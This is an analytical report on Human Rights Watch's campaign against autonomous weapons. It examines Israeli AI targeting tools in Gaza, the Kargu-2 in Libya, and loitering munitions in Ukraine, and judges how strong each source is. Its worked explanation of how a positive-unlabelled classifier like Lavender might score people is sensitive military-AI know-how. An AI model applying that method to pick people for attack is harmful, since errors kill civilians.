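# Human Rights Watch on AI-Enabled Targeting and Drones in Current Conflicts

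## What Human Rights Watch campaigns against, and what evidence it uses

Human Rights Watch (HRW) is an international non-governmental organisation that investigates abuses in more than 100 countries and presses governments to end them. Since 2012 it has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners also call "killer robots". Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets based on sensor data, without a human approving each attack. When the campaign began, HRW was warning about weapons that it said did not yet exist. It now cites Israeli targeting software in Gaza, attack drones in Libya and Ukraine, and US targeting in Iran as evidence that such weapons are arriving. Not all of these are autonomous weapons, even by HRW's own definition, and HRW investigated only some of them itself.

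HRW's arms researchers began this work with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Bonnie Docherty, HRW's senior arms adviser, speaks for HRW at the UN talks in Geneva. HRW and the clinic wrote their first joint report in 2012, as Harvard Law School announced at the time, and later collaborated on *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), a 61-page study of autonomous weapons under human rights law. Because they work together, their agreement about these weapons should not be counted as two independent assessments.

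HRW's technology research covered algorithms in British social security and World Bank cash assistance before it turned to software that armies use to sort people and buildings. This research now overlaps with its work on conflict and arms. Verity Coyle, deputy director of HRW's crisis, conflict and arms division, wrote *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) with Anna Bacciarelli after the Pentagon rejected the limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its products.

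HRW also co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign with other civil society groups in 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The coalition launched publicly in April 2013, with HRW as its coordinator, and had more than 300 member organisations by June 2026. HRW therefore investigates these weapons and also takes a side in the debate about them.

### The 2012 report and its forecast

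On 19 November 2012, HRW and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, a 50-page report on a future danger. Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote in its press release that "fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist," but that high-tech militaries were developing precursors or had already deployed some. It also wrote that many experts, whom it did not name, thought full autonomy possible in 20 to 30 years (2032 to 2042), and that some thought it could come sooner.

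HRW had no weapon to examine, so it argued from the law and from what it took to be the limits of machines. It said a robot could not tell soldiers from civilians well enough, or judge whether the harm to civilians outweighed the military gain. A robot would also feel no compassion, so an autocrat could use it against a population that human troops might refuse to shoot. HRW granted that replacing soldiers with machines might save soldiers' lives, but said it could also make wars easier to start. And if a robot killed unlawfully, a court would struggle to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible. HRW wanted an absolute ban on developing, producing and using such weapons. Steve Goose, then director of its arms division, called for action "before killer robots cross the line from science fiction to feasibility". HRW wanted the ban early because governments that had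 already invested in the weapons would be harder to persuade.

None of those arguments originally depended on battlefield cases, and most still don't. HRW's 2025 report described many of its concerns as intrinsic to the machines, and no single strike could prove or refute that claim. Evidence from current wars has a narrower role. It can show whether the weapons are in use and whether they harm civilians in the ways HRW predicted.

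In September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) referred to "growing reports" that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons. If the reports are right, the weapons arrived about six years before the start of the range that most of the experts expected in 2012. But HRW's terms have also changed, from "fully autonomous weapons" in 2012 to "autonomous weapons systems" by 2025. By then it acknowledged that weapons with varying degrees of autonomy had existed for years, among them Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and the Phalanx, a US gun system that shoots down incoming missiles. It distinguished these weapons on the grounds that they fire at few types of target, for short periods, in a small area. Scoring the 2012 forecast requires deciding first whether weapons like these count, and the press release gives no test for this.

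### The weapons and the software

A person flies a remotely piloted drone from a distance, usually by watching its video feed, and chooses the target and fires. HRW left armed drones out of its original call for a ban, describing them as semi-autonomous and citing them only as a sign of how fast the technology was moving (Human Rights Watch, 2013). Some drones now have terminal guidance, software that steers the aircraft through the last stretch to a target, usually one the operator has already picked. This helps when jamming cuts the radio link, and the operator can still choose the target.

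A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can stay in the air over an area before it strikes a target. Bode and Watts (2023) examined 24 models in *Loitering munitions*. The current models for use against people could stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and had a range of five to 50 kilometres. Most manufacturers told buyers and the public that an operator watches through a two-way datalink and must authorise the attack.

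A decision-support system is software, not a weapon. It recommends targets or estimates civilian harm, while a person decides whether to attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN meetings in Geneva that June, covers decision support and expressly leaves autonomous weapons to the treaty campaign. After those meetings, the Asser Institute (2026), a Dutch centre for international law, reported growing recognition that decision-support systems raise distinct questions.

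The differences are easiest to see in a single hypothetical case. A grey pickup truck is on a road behind the front line. An army believes trucks like it are carrying ammunition and wants to destroy them.

| | Who or what finds the truck | Who or what selects it | Who approves the attack | What hits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The pilot, on a video feed | The pilot or a commander | The pilot or a commander | A missile that the pilot fires |
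| Loitering munition with an operator | The munition's camera, with the operator watching | The operator, sometimes from suggestions by the software | The operator, over the datalink | The munition, which explodes on the truck |
| Decision-support system | Software that combines surveillance data | The software recommends it; an officer accepts or rejects it | A commander | Whatever weapon the commander assigns, such as a jet's bomb |
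| Autonomous weapon system | The weapon's sensors | The weapon's software, which matches it to a target profile | Nobody; a person activated the weapon earlier | The weapon |

In the last row, the person who activated the weapon may not have known that this truck existed. They knew the profile, which was a pickup of a certain size and heat on a certain road, and a farmer's pickup may fit it just as well.

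A loitering munition can move from the second row to the fourth without any change that a bystander would notice. Bode and Watts found that manufacturers of some models hinted at a built-in ability to attack without human intervention, even while describing an operator as in charge. Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade loitering munitions, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission with them "pretty much exists today". This makes it risky to classify weapons by model. HRW's June 2026 briefing lists several loitering munitions by name as autonomous weapons, including Israel's Harpy, originally designed to seek out and destroy radars. Bode and Watts agreed that experts widely regard the Harpy as autonomous, but they concluded in 2023 that loitering munitions in general did not appear to be in use that way. HRW's list is based on what the weapons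 can do, while Bode and Watts were describing how soldiers had used them. A claim that a machine chose the target in a particular strike needs evidence of how the weapon was used.

Decision-support systems, in the third row, raise a different problem. A commander approves the attack on the truck, but may have had little time to decide or no way to see why the software picked it. HRW worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, even against contrary evidence. If officers accept nearly every recommendation, their approval adds little, and the system begins to work like those in the fourth row. HRW's answer to both problems is a standard it calls meaningful human control, under which a person understands the system, can intervene, and limits where, when and against what it acts. HRW does not specify how much understanding or time is enough.

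If the autonomous weapon were looking for people instead of trucks, HRW would ban it outright. To find a person, the weapon would have to rely on stand-ins such as weight, heat or sound. HRW and its partners call this reduction of people to data points that machines sort "digital dehumanization". The objection is as much moral as legal, and it would remain even if the sensors made no mistakes.

### Three rules of war

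HRW judges all of these systems by international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in armed conflict. It cites three of those rules repeatedly.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, so a gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at the ambulance behind it.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander who knows that a lone sniper is in an apartment block full of families must not destroy the block to kill the sniper.

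Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to reduce harm to civilians, such as checking the target and choosing the weapon and the time of the attack. An air force that wants to bomb an ammunition store beside a market can wait until night, when the market is empty. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, so a platoon under fire is required to do less than a headquarters with a week to plan.

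All three rules depend partly on what the attacker knew or could have found out. If the grey pickup turns out to have been carrying a family, their deaths are terrible but do not by themselves establish whether anyone broke the law. A lawyer would ask what the attacker saw, what harm the attacker expected, and what checks there was time to make. If software was involved, the lawyer would also ask what it showed the attacker and whether the attacker had any reason to doubt it. The army that carried out the strike holds most of that information, which is the main reason HRW's evidence is so uneven.

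### Where the evidence comes from

Leaked data and military documents give HRW its closest view of how a system works. An analyst can use them to work out what information a tool takes in, how old or crude that information is, and what its makers meant it to do. A tool whose map undercounts the people left in a neighbourhood is flawed, whatever the army says about it. But a leak shows a tool at one point in time, often incompletely, and someone has to establish that it is genuine. It rarely includes a record of how officers used the tool on a given day, and the army may have altered the tool since. To link a flawed tool to a particular death, HRW would also need strike records. The June 2026 briefing respects this limit in its finding on four Israeli digital tools in Gaza, which concerns risk rather than any one attack. It said that the tools raise the risk of civilian harm and create conditions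 in which Israeli forces "may" violate the law.

Field researchers can establish who died, when, and whether any soldiers or weapons were nearby, either by visiting the site of a strike or by interviewing survivors by telephone and matching videos to the location. Fragments may identify the model of the munition, and several similar strikes on the same road can reveal a pattern. But investigators usually cannot tell from the wreckage whether an operator approved the attack or the software acted alone, because a loitering munition leaves the same fragments either way. The control logs and datalink recordings might settle the question, but the attacker holds them.

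For much of the rest, HRW relies on other people's reports. A UN panel of experts has an official mandate and can question governments, but to protect its informants it may disclose so little that readers cannot tell what evidence supports a claim. Journalists sometimes find insiders who describe daily practice that documents and strike sites would not reveal, such as how long an officer looked at each recommendation before approving it. These insiders are often anonymous, though, and may know only one unit during one period of a war. Multiple articles may also rely on the same paragraph in a UN report, in which case they count as one source.

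Manufacturers know their products better than anyone outside the army that uses them, but they also want to sell them. Bode and Watts warned that much of the public information about loitering munitions comes from a small set of sources, often with ties to the makers, and tends to serve commercial ends. A company may emphasize autonomy to impress a buyer and emphasize the human operator when critics are listening. A brochure is decent evidence of what a company wants people to believe a weapon can do, but it is poor evidence of what the weapon does in combat and no evidence of whether soldiers used an autonomous mode on a particular day.

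HRW's June 2026 briefing mixes these kinds of evidence. Its passage on current wars cites HRW's own research for Gaza, a think-tank study for Ukraine and a statement by the US military command for Iran. HRW mostly matches its wording to the strength of the source. It says it "has documented" the Israeli tools, but that a drone in Libya was "reportedly" autonomous, citing a UN panel. It is less careful about the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, which it lists as an autonomous weapon without any such qualifier, citing a *Forbes* article.

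## The Israeli targeting tools in Gaza: what HRW analysed and found

HRW published its main investigation of targeting software, a question-and-answer document, on 10 September 2024. It assessed four of the Israeli military's digital tools and concluded that they use faulty data and inexact approximations to inform military decisions. HRW's researchers had no access to the tools. They relied on public statements by Israeli officials, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and material the Israeli military had published, some of it apparently by mistake. According to the accompanying press release, Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024), HRW sent the military a letter with detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer by publication.

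HRW acknowledged that it could not document when or where the military used the tools, or to what extent officers combined them with other intelligence, so it does not attribute any deaths to them. HRW's main finding in the full document is that the tools "use" faulty data, but in a press release the same day it wrote that they "appear to rely on" such data. The evidence supports the more cautious wording in the press release.

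### The four tools

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | The fault HRW alleges | HRW's main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation monitor | Phone locations estimated from cell towers, and other surveillance data | A live map of Gaza in 620 blocks, coloured by how many residents have left | Phone signals are a poor guide to how many people remain | Journalists' accounts of seeing it; data exposed online |
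| Lavender | Surveillance data on Gaza's residents, and examples of suspected militants | A score for how likely each person is to belong to an armed group | The score rests on resemblance and on data that is probably biased and incomplete | An officer's presentation, a commander's book and media reports |
| The Gospel | Surveillance data | Lists of buildings and other structures to attack | Much the same as for Lavender | Media reports and articles on the military's website |
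| Where's Daddy? | Phone locations of people already marked as targets | An alert when a marked person enters a place, often a family home | A phone's location does not prove where its owner is | Media reports; HRW confirmed that a tool with this function is in use |

On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south within 24 hours. At a command headquarters in Beersheba, officers showed journalists the evacuation monitor and said it helped inform what forces could do in each block and which weapons they would use. The monitor reportedly tracked over one million phones. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war and about 2.3 million residents, so each phone had to represent roughly two people.

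In phone data, a resident whose battery is flat can look like one who has left. Israel had cut the power lines into Gaza, the only power station had run out of fuel, and bombing had damaged the telephone network. HRW warned that a commander could wrongly conclude that a block was empty, or nearly so, and attack it. This reasoning is sound but limited, because HRW did not know what other information the commander would have considered.

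HRW's most original evidence also concerns this tool. In May 2024 its researchers found data in the source code of the website where the military published evacuation information. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures, the surnames of the largest extended families, information about civilian movements and the military's presence, and a running count of attacks. HRW mapped the entries on troop presence and found that they matched mid-November 2023, when Israeli forces held most of northern Gaza but had not yet entered Khan Yunis in the south. The population figures were consistent with census data about ten years old.

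Old census figures matter because an error in the starting population also distorts the estimate of how many people remain. If the census gives a block 1,000 residents but 1,300 now live there, and phone data indicates that three-quarters have left, an officer will expect 250 people when there are 325. The estimate can also be too high, in a block that people had left before the war. HRW could not definitively confirm where the data came from or what the military used it for, and said that the monitor may draw on other sources. The leak is good evidence that the military held crude population data, but much weaker evidence that anyone used it to plan a strike.

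HRW had less information about The Gospel, known in Hebrew as Habsora. Citing media reports, it said that the tool identifies four categories of target, including the family homes of suspected militants and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, uses the same categories, but for the targets that Israeli aircraft struck rather than those the software recommended. Israeli spokesmen said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets, but it is not known how many of these The Gospel had suggested.

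On Where's Daddy?, HRW argued that people in a war zone often change phones and numbers, and that neither cell tower nor GPS data can locate a phone precisely enough for an attack. An officer quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) said it often happened that a marked man gave his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else, and the military bombed that person at home with his family.

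### How Lavender probably scores people

HRW's technical account of Lavender relies largely on a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023 by the head of the artificial intelligence centre at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quoted the officer, "Col. Yoav", describing a system that uses a list of people already incriminated to find "dangerous people". The colonel said the system did in seconds what would once have taken hundreds of investigators weeks. HRW believes this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

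HRW identified the method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program learns from some confirmed examples of a class and a large set of unlabelled cases that may or may not belong to it. But HRW wrongly described the unlabelled data as "negative", which would mean that everyone missing from the military's list is a civilian. The unlabelled group is a mixture, and the method is meant to find the class members in it. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, where a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may be healthy or may never have gone to a doctor. The paper calls it the "most naive" assumption to treat all unlabelled cases as negative.

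The standard correction comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. An engineer first trains a program to estimate how likely it is that a person with certain data is already on the list. Only members have labels, so this probability equals the chance that the person is a member, multiplied by the chance that a member has a label. Call the latter c, the share of members already labelled. If c is the same for every kind of member, the engineer can divide by it:

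P(member | data) = P(labelled | data) / c

Suppose 100 men in Gaza have similar contacts, phone records and addresses, and 20 of them are on the list, so P(labelled | data) is 0.2. If the list covers a quarter of all members (c = 0.25), 80 of the 100 are members, and the probability of membership is 0.8. If the list covers half of all members (c = 0.5), 40 of the 100 are members, and the probability is 0.4. The gap is wider for the 80 men who are not on the list, the only ones the army learns anything new about. Sixty of them are members if c is 0.25, but only 20 are if c is 0.5.

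Dividing every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged, as Elkan and Noto pointed out. An army that attacked the thousand highest scorers would attack the same thousand people whatever c was, but it could be badly wrong about how many of them were civilians. The data alone cannot determine c. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) explains that a shortage of labels may mean either that there are few members or that the list misses most of them. The army would need further assumptions or an estimate from another source to tell which.

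All this assumes the known members are typical of the rest. They probably weren't in Gaza, since a senior officer told +972 Magazine that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. Suppose the list covers a quarter of members overall, but half of those who behave like well-watched commanders and a tenth of those who behave like obscure foot soldiers. A man who resembles the commanders and has a raw score of 0.2 has a true probability of 0.4, but the correction gives 0.8. A man who resembles the foot soldiers and has a raw score of 0.05 has a true probability of 0.5, but the correction gives 0.2. The correction therefore ranks the first man above the second, although the second is more likely to be a member. Engineers can adjust for this if they know which kinds of member were more likely to be labelled, but they can't learn that from the list.

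The labels may also be false. Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that every labelled person is a member, but a source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A program trained with rescue workers labelled as members will give higher scores to people who communicate like rescue workers, and changing c cannot correct this. HRW raised a similar concern about how Israel defines terrorist groups. Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and if the military used such broad definitions to train Lavender, the scores would reflect them.

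Israel's actual method remains unknown. The military may use the Elkan and Noto correction, a better one or none. HRW wrote that the process relies to a large degree on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too harsh on the method, whose behaviour is well understood when its assumptions hold, but nobody outside the military can check whether they do. HRW has even less evidence for its suggestion that The Gospel probably uses the same method.

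### What Israeli officers told +972

The best-known figures about Lavender come not from HRW but from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 and Local Call. Four of them said the system had at one point marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets and found that it had correctly identified people's affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

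If 10% of the 37,000 were errors, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the entire list in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would have taken about 6,200 hours, or roughly six ten-hour days for 100 analysts. That is a lot of work in the first weeks of a war, but possible for a large intelligence service.

The 3,700 is a rough estimate of people marked, not of people killed. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone would allow a true figure between about 2,500 and 5,000. The senior officer said that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it didn't have enough targets, and that the system began to mark police officers and civil defence staff when "operative" was defined more broadly. Lower-scoring names should include more mistakes, so a 10% error rate measured on a stricter list would be too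 low for a longer one. "Affiliation" is also a looser test than the legal one, so a clerk on the Hamas payroll might count as a correct result and still be a civilian.

The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reported the same testimony, which +972 had shared with the newspaper before publication, so the two articles are one source for these figures. The Guardian also reported that prewar US and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. If Lavender was right about 90% of the 37,000 people it flagged, it had found about 33,300 members. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that the system also covered, may explain the excess, but so may a broad definition of membership.

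Separate reporting also supports what the officers said about the rules for strikes. Two of them said that in the early weeks the army permitted the killing of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. According to Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the New York Times' December 2024 investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, found that the military had raised its limit to as many as 20 civilians within hours of the Hamas attack. The military halved the limit for some strikes on low-ranking militants from November 2023. These findings do not corroborate Lavender's error rate or the 20-second reviews.

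### Human approval and the law

HRW said that the four tools are not autonomous weapons, since a person still decides on each attack and carries it out. But an army that uses them must obey the laws of war, and HRW focused on the rules of distinction and precautions. Those laws presume that a person is a civilian. HRW objected that Lavender reverses this presumption by calculating suspicion for an entire population from behaviour that is often innocent. The book by Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel, lists frequent changes of phone or address as possible grounds for suspicion, though both are ordinary in a bombed city.

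HRW's most serious legal conclusion is that attacks would violate the laws of war, and could be war crimes, if Israeli forces act on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny or additional information and civilians are harmed as a result. HRW said this had been "reported" but did not claim to have established it. On Where's Daddy?, it accepted that an army may lawfully attack a commander at home, but said it was unclear whether officers were weighing the harm to the family. It rejected "power targets" as a legal category because each building must qualify as a military target in its own right. HRW also objected under human rights law to the mass surveillance, much of it from before the war, that feeds the tools.

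HRW warned that pressure to produce many targets quickly makes automation bias more likely. Israeli officers had said publicly that the tools let them generate in days as many targets as had once taken a year. But according to the +972 testimony, officers knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and their superiors had measured the error rate, judged it acceptable for junior targets and dropped the requirement to check. This is more deliberate than automation bias, and training officers to distrust software would not help much if their orders were to accept its output.

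HRW also warned that digital dehumanization may make it easier for an army to decide whom to harm. The document offers no direct evidence of this from Gaza, but an officer who spoke to +972 described something close to it. He trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said that the machine "did it coldly. And that made it easier." HRW's concern is that last remark, though a defender of the software could quote the same officer, since a grieving soldier may be a worse judge than a program.

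### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) answered The Guardian's questions in April 2024. In June it published a longer account of Lavender and The Gospel (IDF, 2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. The table lists the claims the IDF disputes alongside its replies.

| Claim | Israeli military's reply |
|---|---|
| Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants (HRW, +972) | The military uses no AI that identifies operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence. |
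| Lavender produced lists of people to kill (+972) | It is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and inclusion cannot be the sole basis for making someone a target. |
| The Gospel generates targets almost automatically (+972) | It suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion independently. |
| Officers approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds (+972) | A trained analyst must identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. A commander then decides whether to strike. |
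| The army set a fixed number of permissible civilian deaths per junior militant (+972) | Commanders assess the military advantage and the expected civilian harm for each strike, never by category. |
| The tools may increase civilian harm (HRW) | They make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error. |

In most of these replies, the military describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders relaxed the procedures, and only records of individual strikes would show how often that happened. The denial that any AI predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the colonel's 2023 talk about finding "dangerous people" from a list of known ones. The military hasn't explained this apparent conflict. It may distinguish between suggesting that someone is dangerous and identifying that person as a terrorist,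 or the colonel may have been referring to a different system.

The reply confirms much of HRW's description of The Gospel: the software combines large datasets and recommends objects that may have a military use. The June account does not mention Where's Daddy? or the evacuation monitor. HRW quoted the military's description of Lavender as a database but did not address the approval procedures that the military had set out three months before HRW published. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military also told *The Washington Post* that, if anything, its tools had "minimized collateral damage". The military has published no error rates or strike records to support this claim, which would be an important point in the tools' favour if true.

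Independent researchers have relied on much the same material. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, cautioned that reporting on the system is limited and difficult to verify, and argued that commanders need to understand such software better and have enough time to check its results. In a later post for the Lieber Institute, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin argued that the 20-second review could not satisfy the rule of distinction, even as an occasional practice. The post describes Lavender as using supervised learning, in which the training data carry labels for every class, whereas HRW identified positive-unlabelled learning. This basic disagreement shows how little outsiders know about the system.

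In *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia (2025) also accepted that outsiders cannot determine exactly how the tools work, but concluded that the military had used them to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it. Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argued that AI targeting is not inherently inhumane, and that a military that demanded strong evidence for each target could use the same software to spare civilians. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, a military studies article, credits the tools with transforming the campaign's "tempo and precision". Almost everything that officers have said in public and in private is consistent with the claim about tempo, but the claim about precision is disputed.

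Later reports described another tool but did not settle that dispute. In March 2025 +972 reported that Unit 8200 was developing a large language model, trained on Palestinians' intercepted Arabic conversations, that analysts could question about particular people. In August 2025 journalists revealed a classified Israeli military database indicating that Israel believed it had killed about 8,900 militants by that May. Common Dreams reported that this figure, compared with the total death toll, implied that at least 83% of the Palestinians killed were civilians. Nothing published so far shows that the database was Lavender, or how many of the dead Lavender had marked.

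## Drones in Libya and Ukraine: reports of autonomy and HRW's field research

The best-known account of an autonomous weapon attacking people is paragraph 63 of a 548-page report on the end of Libya's civil war, published in March 2021 by a panel of experts working for the UN Security Council. The paragraph covers the spring of 2020, when forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli, using Turkish weapons, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints the passage as a teaching case for the Red Cross's online casebook.

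The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, and by other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The Kargu-2 is a seven-kilogram Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. It can fly for 30 minutes and up to ten kilometres.

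A drone's data connection is the radio link that carries video to the operator and commands back to the drone. A munition that doesn't need this link can complete an attack even when an enemy jams the link, but that doesn't show whether the operator or the drone chose the target. The operator may have entered coordinates before launch, marked a truck on the screen and left the drone to follow it, or sent the drone to search an area for anything resembling a truck. The panel's word "find" suggests a search, but the manufacturer, STM, had advertised in 2018 that an operator could "fire-and-forget" by entering coordinates, which doesn't require the drone to search for a target.

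The panel also left open whether anyone used the autonomous mode. Its phrase "without requiring" describes what the weapon could do, and an operator may have been watching the video throughout. Its "or" leaves it unclear which weapon carried out which attack. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir air-defence systems of Haftar's forces, although James Vincent of *The Verge*, whose article Rešlová also reprinted, took it to refer to the forces themselves. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that machine learning was used, but conceded that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not it is in autonomous mode.

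STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, denied this in June 2021, saying that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. A spokesperson called the panel's information "speculative, unverified". In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) compared these statements with the company's earlier marketing, which had offered "both autonomous and manual modes". After the UN report, STM dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the drone and emphasised the operator. Bode and Watts concluded that STM had probably changed its language but not the technology. The denial is therefore hard to trust, but the earlier marketing isn't necessarily reliable either, so HRW's word for the Libyan case, "reportedly", is about right.

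### Coordinates, terminal guidance and target selection

Much of the confusion over drones in Ukraine comes from using "autonomous" for three different functions. The earlier example of the grey pickup truck shows how they differ.

With preset coordinates, a planner chooses a target, perhaps hours before the strike, and enters its location. The drone flies there by satellite navigation and explodes, even if the truck it was meant to hit has left and a school bus has parked in its place.

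With terminal guidance, an operator marks a truck on the video feed. Software then tracks the marked shape from one camera frame to the next and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the link. A person chose that truck moments before the strike, but the software may still switch to a similar one beside it, and the operator can't call off the attack once the link is gone.

With independent target selection, the software compares camera images with a target profile and attacks a match that no person has looked at. Only this function makes a drone an autonomous weapon by HRW's definition. It also demands more of the software than tracking does, because the software has to work out what an object is, not just recognise the same object as a moment ago.

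### The Lancet, the Shahed-136 and the Saker Scout

The Lancet-3 is a 12-kilogram Russian loitering munition with a range of 40 kilometres. It sends video to an operator, who can inspect a target before the strike. Its maker, ZALA Aero, says it can also locate and strike a given target autonomously, and a *Forbes* report described a mode in which it flies to a holding area and finds a target with its camera. Bode and Watts found these claims in marketing and press reports, which do not establish that Russian soldiers used such a mode. Their information on Ukraine ends in January 2023.

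English-language media widely reported that the KUB, another drone from the same company, used artificial intelligence to recognise targets. Bode and Watts traced this claim to a company fact sheet that described a technology ZALA was developing but did not mention the KUB.

The evidence on the Shahed-136 is better, because investigators have recovered and inspected several in Ukraine. This Iranian-designed drone can carry a warhead of roughly 30 to 50 kilograms up to 2,500 kilometres. In the version Russia used in 2022, a person selected a fixed target and loaded its satellite coordinates, and an autopilot flew the drone there. Some analysts thought operators could also send new coordinates during flight. One strike in October 2022 hit an apartment building in Kyiv and killed three people, including a pregnant woman.

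After the attacks on Kyiv, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a statement by Connolly, *Loitering munitions with autonomous capabilities used in Ukraine*, which cited the Shahed drone's "autonomous flight capabilities" as part of a trend towards autonomy in weapons. An autopilot flies the drone autonomously but doesn't choose what it hits. Bode and Watts left the Shahed out of their catalogue because it was not designed to loiter, and classed it as a "direct attack munition".

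The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, is the only one of the three for which HRW cites a report of independent target selection in combat. The report, an October 2023 *Forbes* article, states in its headline that Ukraine's AI drones "seek and attack" Russian forces without human oversight. If that is accurate, the software selects the target and the Scout is an autonomous weapon. But this is a press report, not an examination of wreckage or control logs.

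These sources are too old to show what Russian or Ukrainian drones can do in late 2026. HRW's June 2026 briefing describes target recognition and weapon guidance as shaping the war, which is a weaker claim than saying that weapons choose their own targets. It also cites a March 2026 Reuters report that Ukraine had opened its battlefield data to its allies' AI models. Engineers can use such data to improve target recognition for both terminal guidance and autonomous weapons.

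### What the 2023 catalogue found

Bode and Watts built their catalogue to find out how far manufacturers had automated the targeting functions of loitering munitions. For each of the 24 models, they recorded the range, sensors, warhead, intended targets, the operator's role, and any automation of flight or attack. They preferred documents from manufacturers and defence ministries, then used the trade press, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers checked the Chinese and Russian material. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of the models.

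All 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts examined appeared to have some automated navigation. At least eight, including the Kargu-2 and both models of the American Switchblade, were advertised or reported as having software to recognise targets or objects. Fourteen could carry fragmentation warheads suited to attacks on people. Older loitering munitions had mostly targeted radars, so Bode and Watts saw a shift towards targets that are easier to confuse with civilians, and towards weapons marketed for fighting in cities.

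Bode and Watts deliberately included weapons known from recent wars, and also some that never entered service, so the figure of eight out of 24 can't be used to estimate how common target recognition was worldwide. Many models appeared to have the latent autonomy that some makers had hinted at, but Bode and Watts said they could not know whether soldiers used it.

### HRW's list of autonomous weapons

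Human Rights Watch's June 2026 briefing gives five examples of autonomous weapons that use AI in critical functions. A single footnote supports the list, and it covers some of the examples much more fully than others.

| Weapon | Source in HRW's footnote | Who selects the target | Basis for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout (Ukraine) | *Forbes*, October 2023 | The software, according to the headline | One press report |
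| Lancet (Russia) | A pointer to a "discussion below" | An operator, or the software in one reported mode | Maker's claims and press reports |
| Harpy (Israel) | None | The munition, which homes in on radar signals | Its design, as the maker and experts describe it |
| SkyStriker (Israel) | None | An operator | Maker's brochure and remarks by a company official |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | UN panel, paragraphs 63 and 64 | An operator, according to STM since 2021; STM had earlier advertised an autonomous mode too | Maker's claims, which conflict; UN panel |

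HRW says it will discuss the Lancet later in the briefing but never does, perhaps because someone cut the passage and left in the reference to it.

The SkyStriker is the least convincing entry. Its maker, Elbit Systems, calls it "fully autonomous" but says in the same sentence that it strikes "operator-designated targets". According to Bode and Watts, an operator reportedly inspects the target first and can abort the strike until two seconds before impact. If that description is right, the SkyStriker has terminal guidance, and HRW's definition would exclude it.

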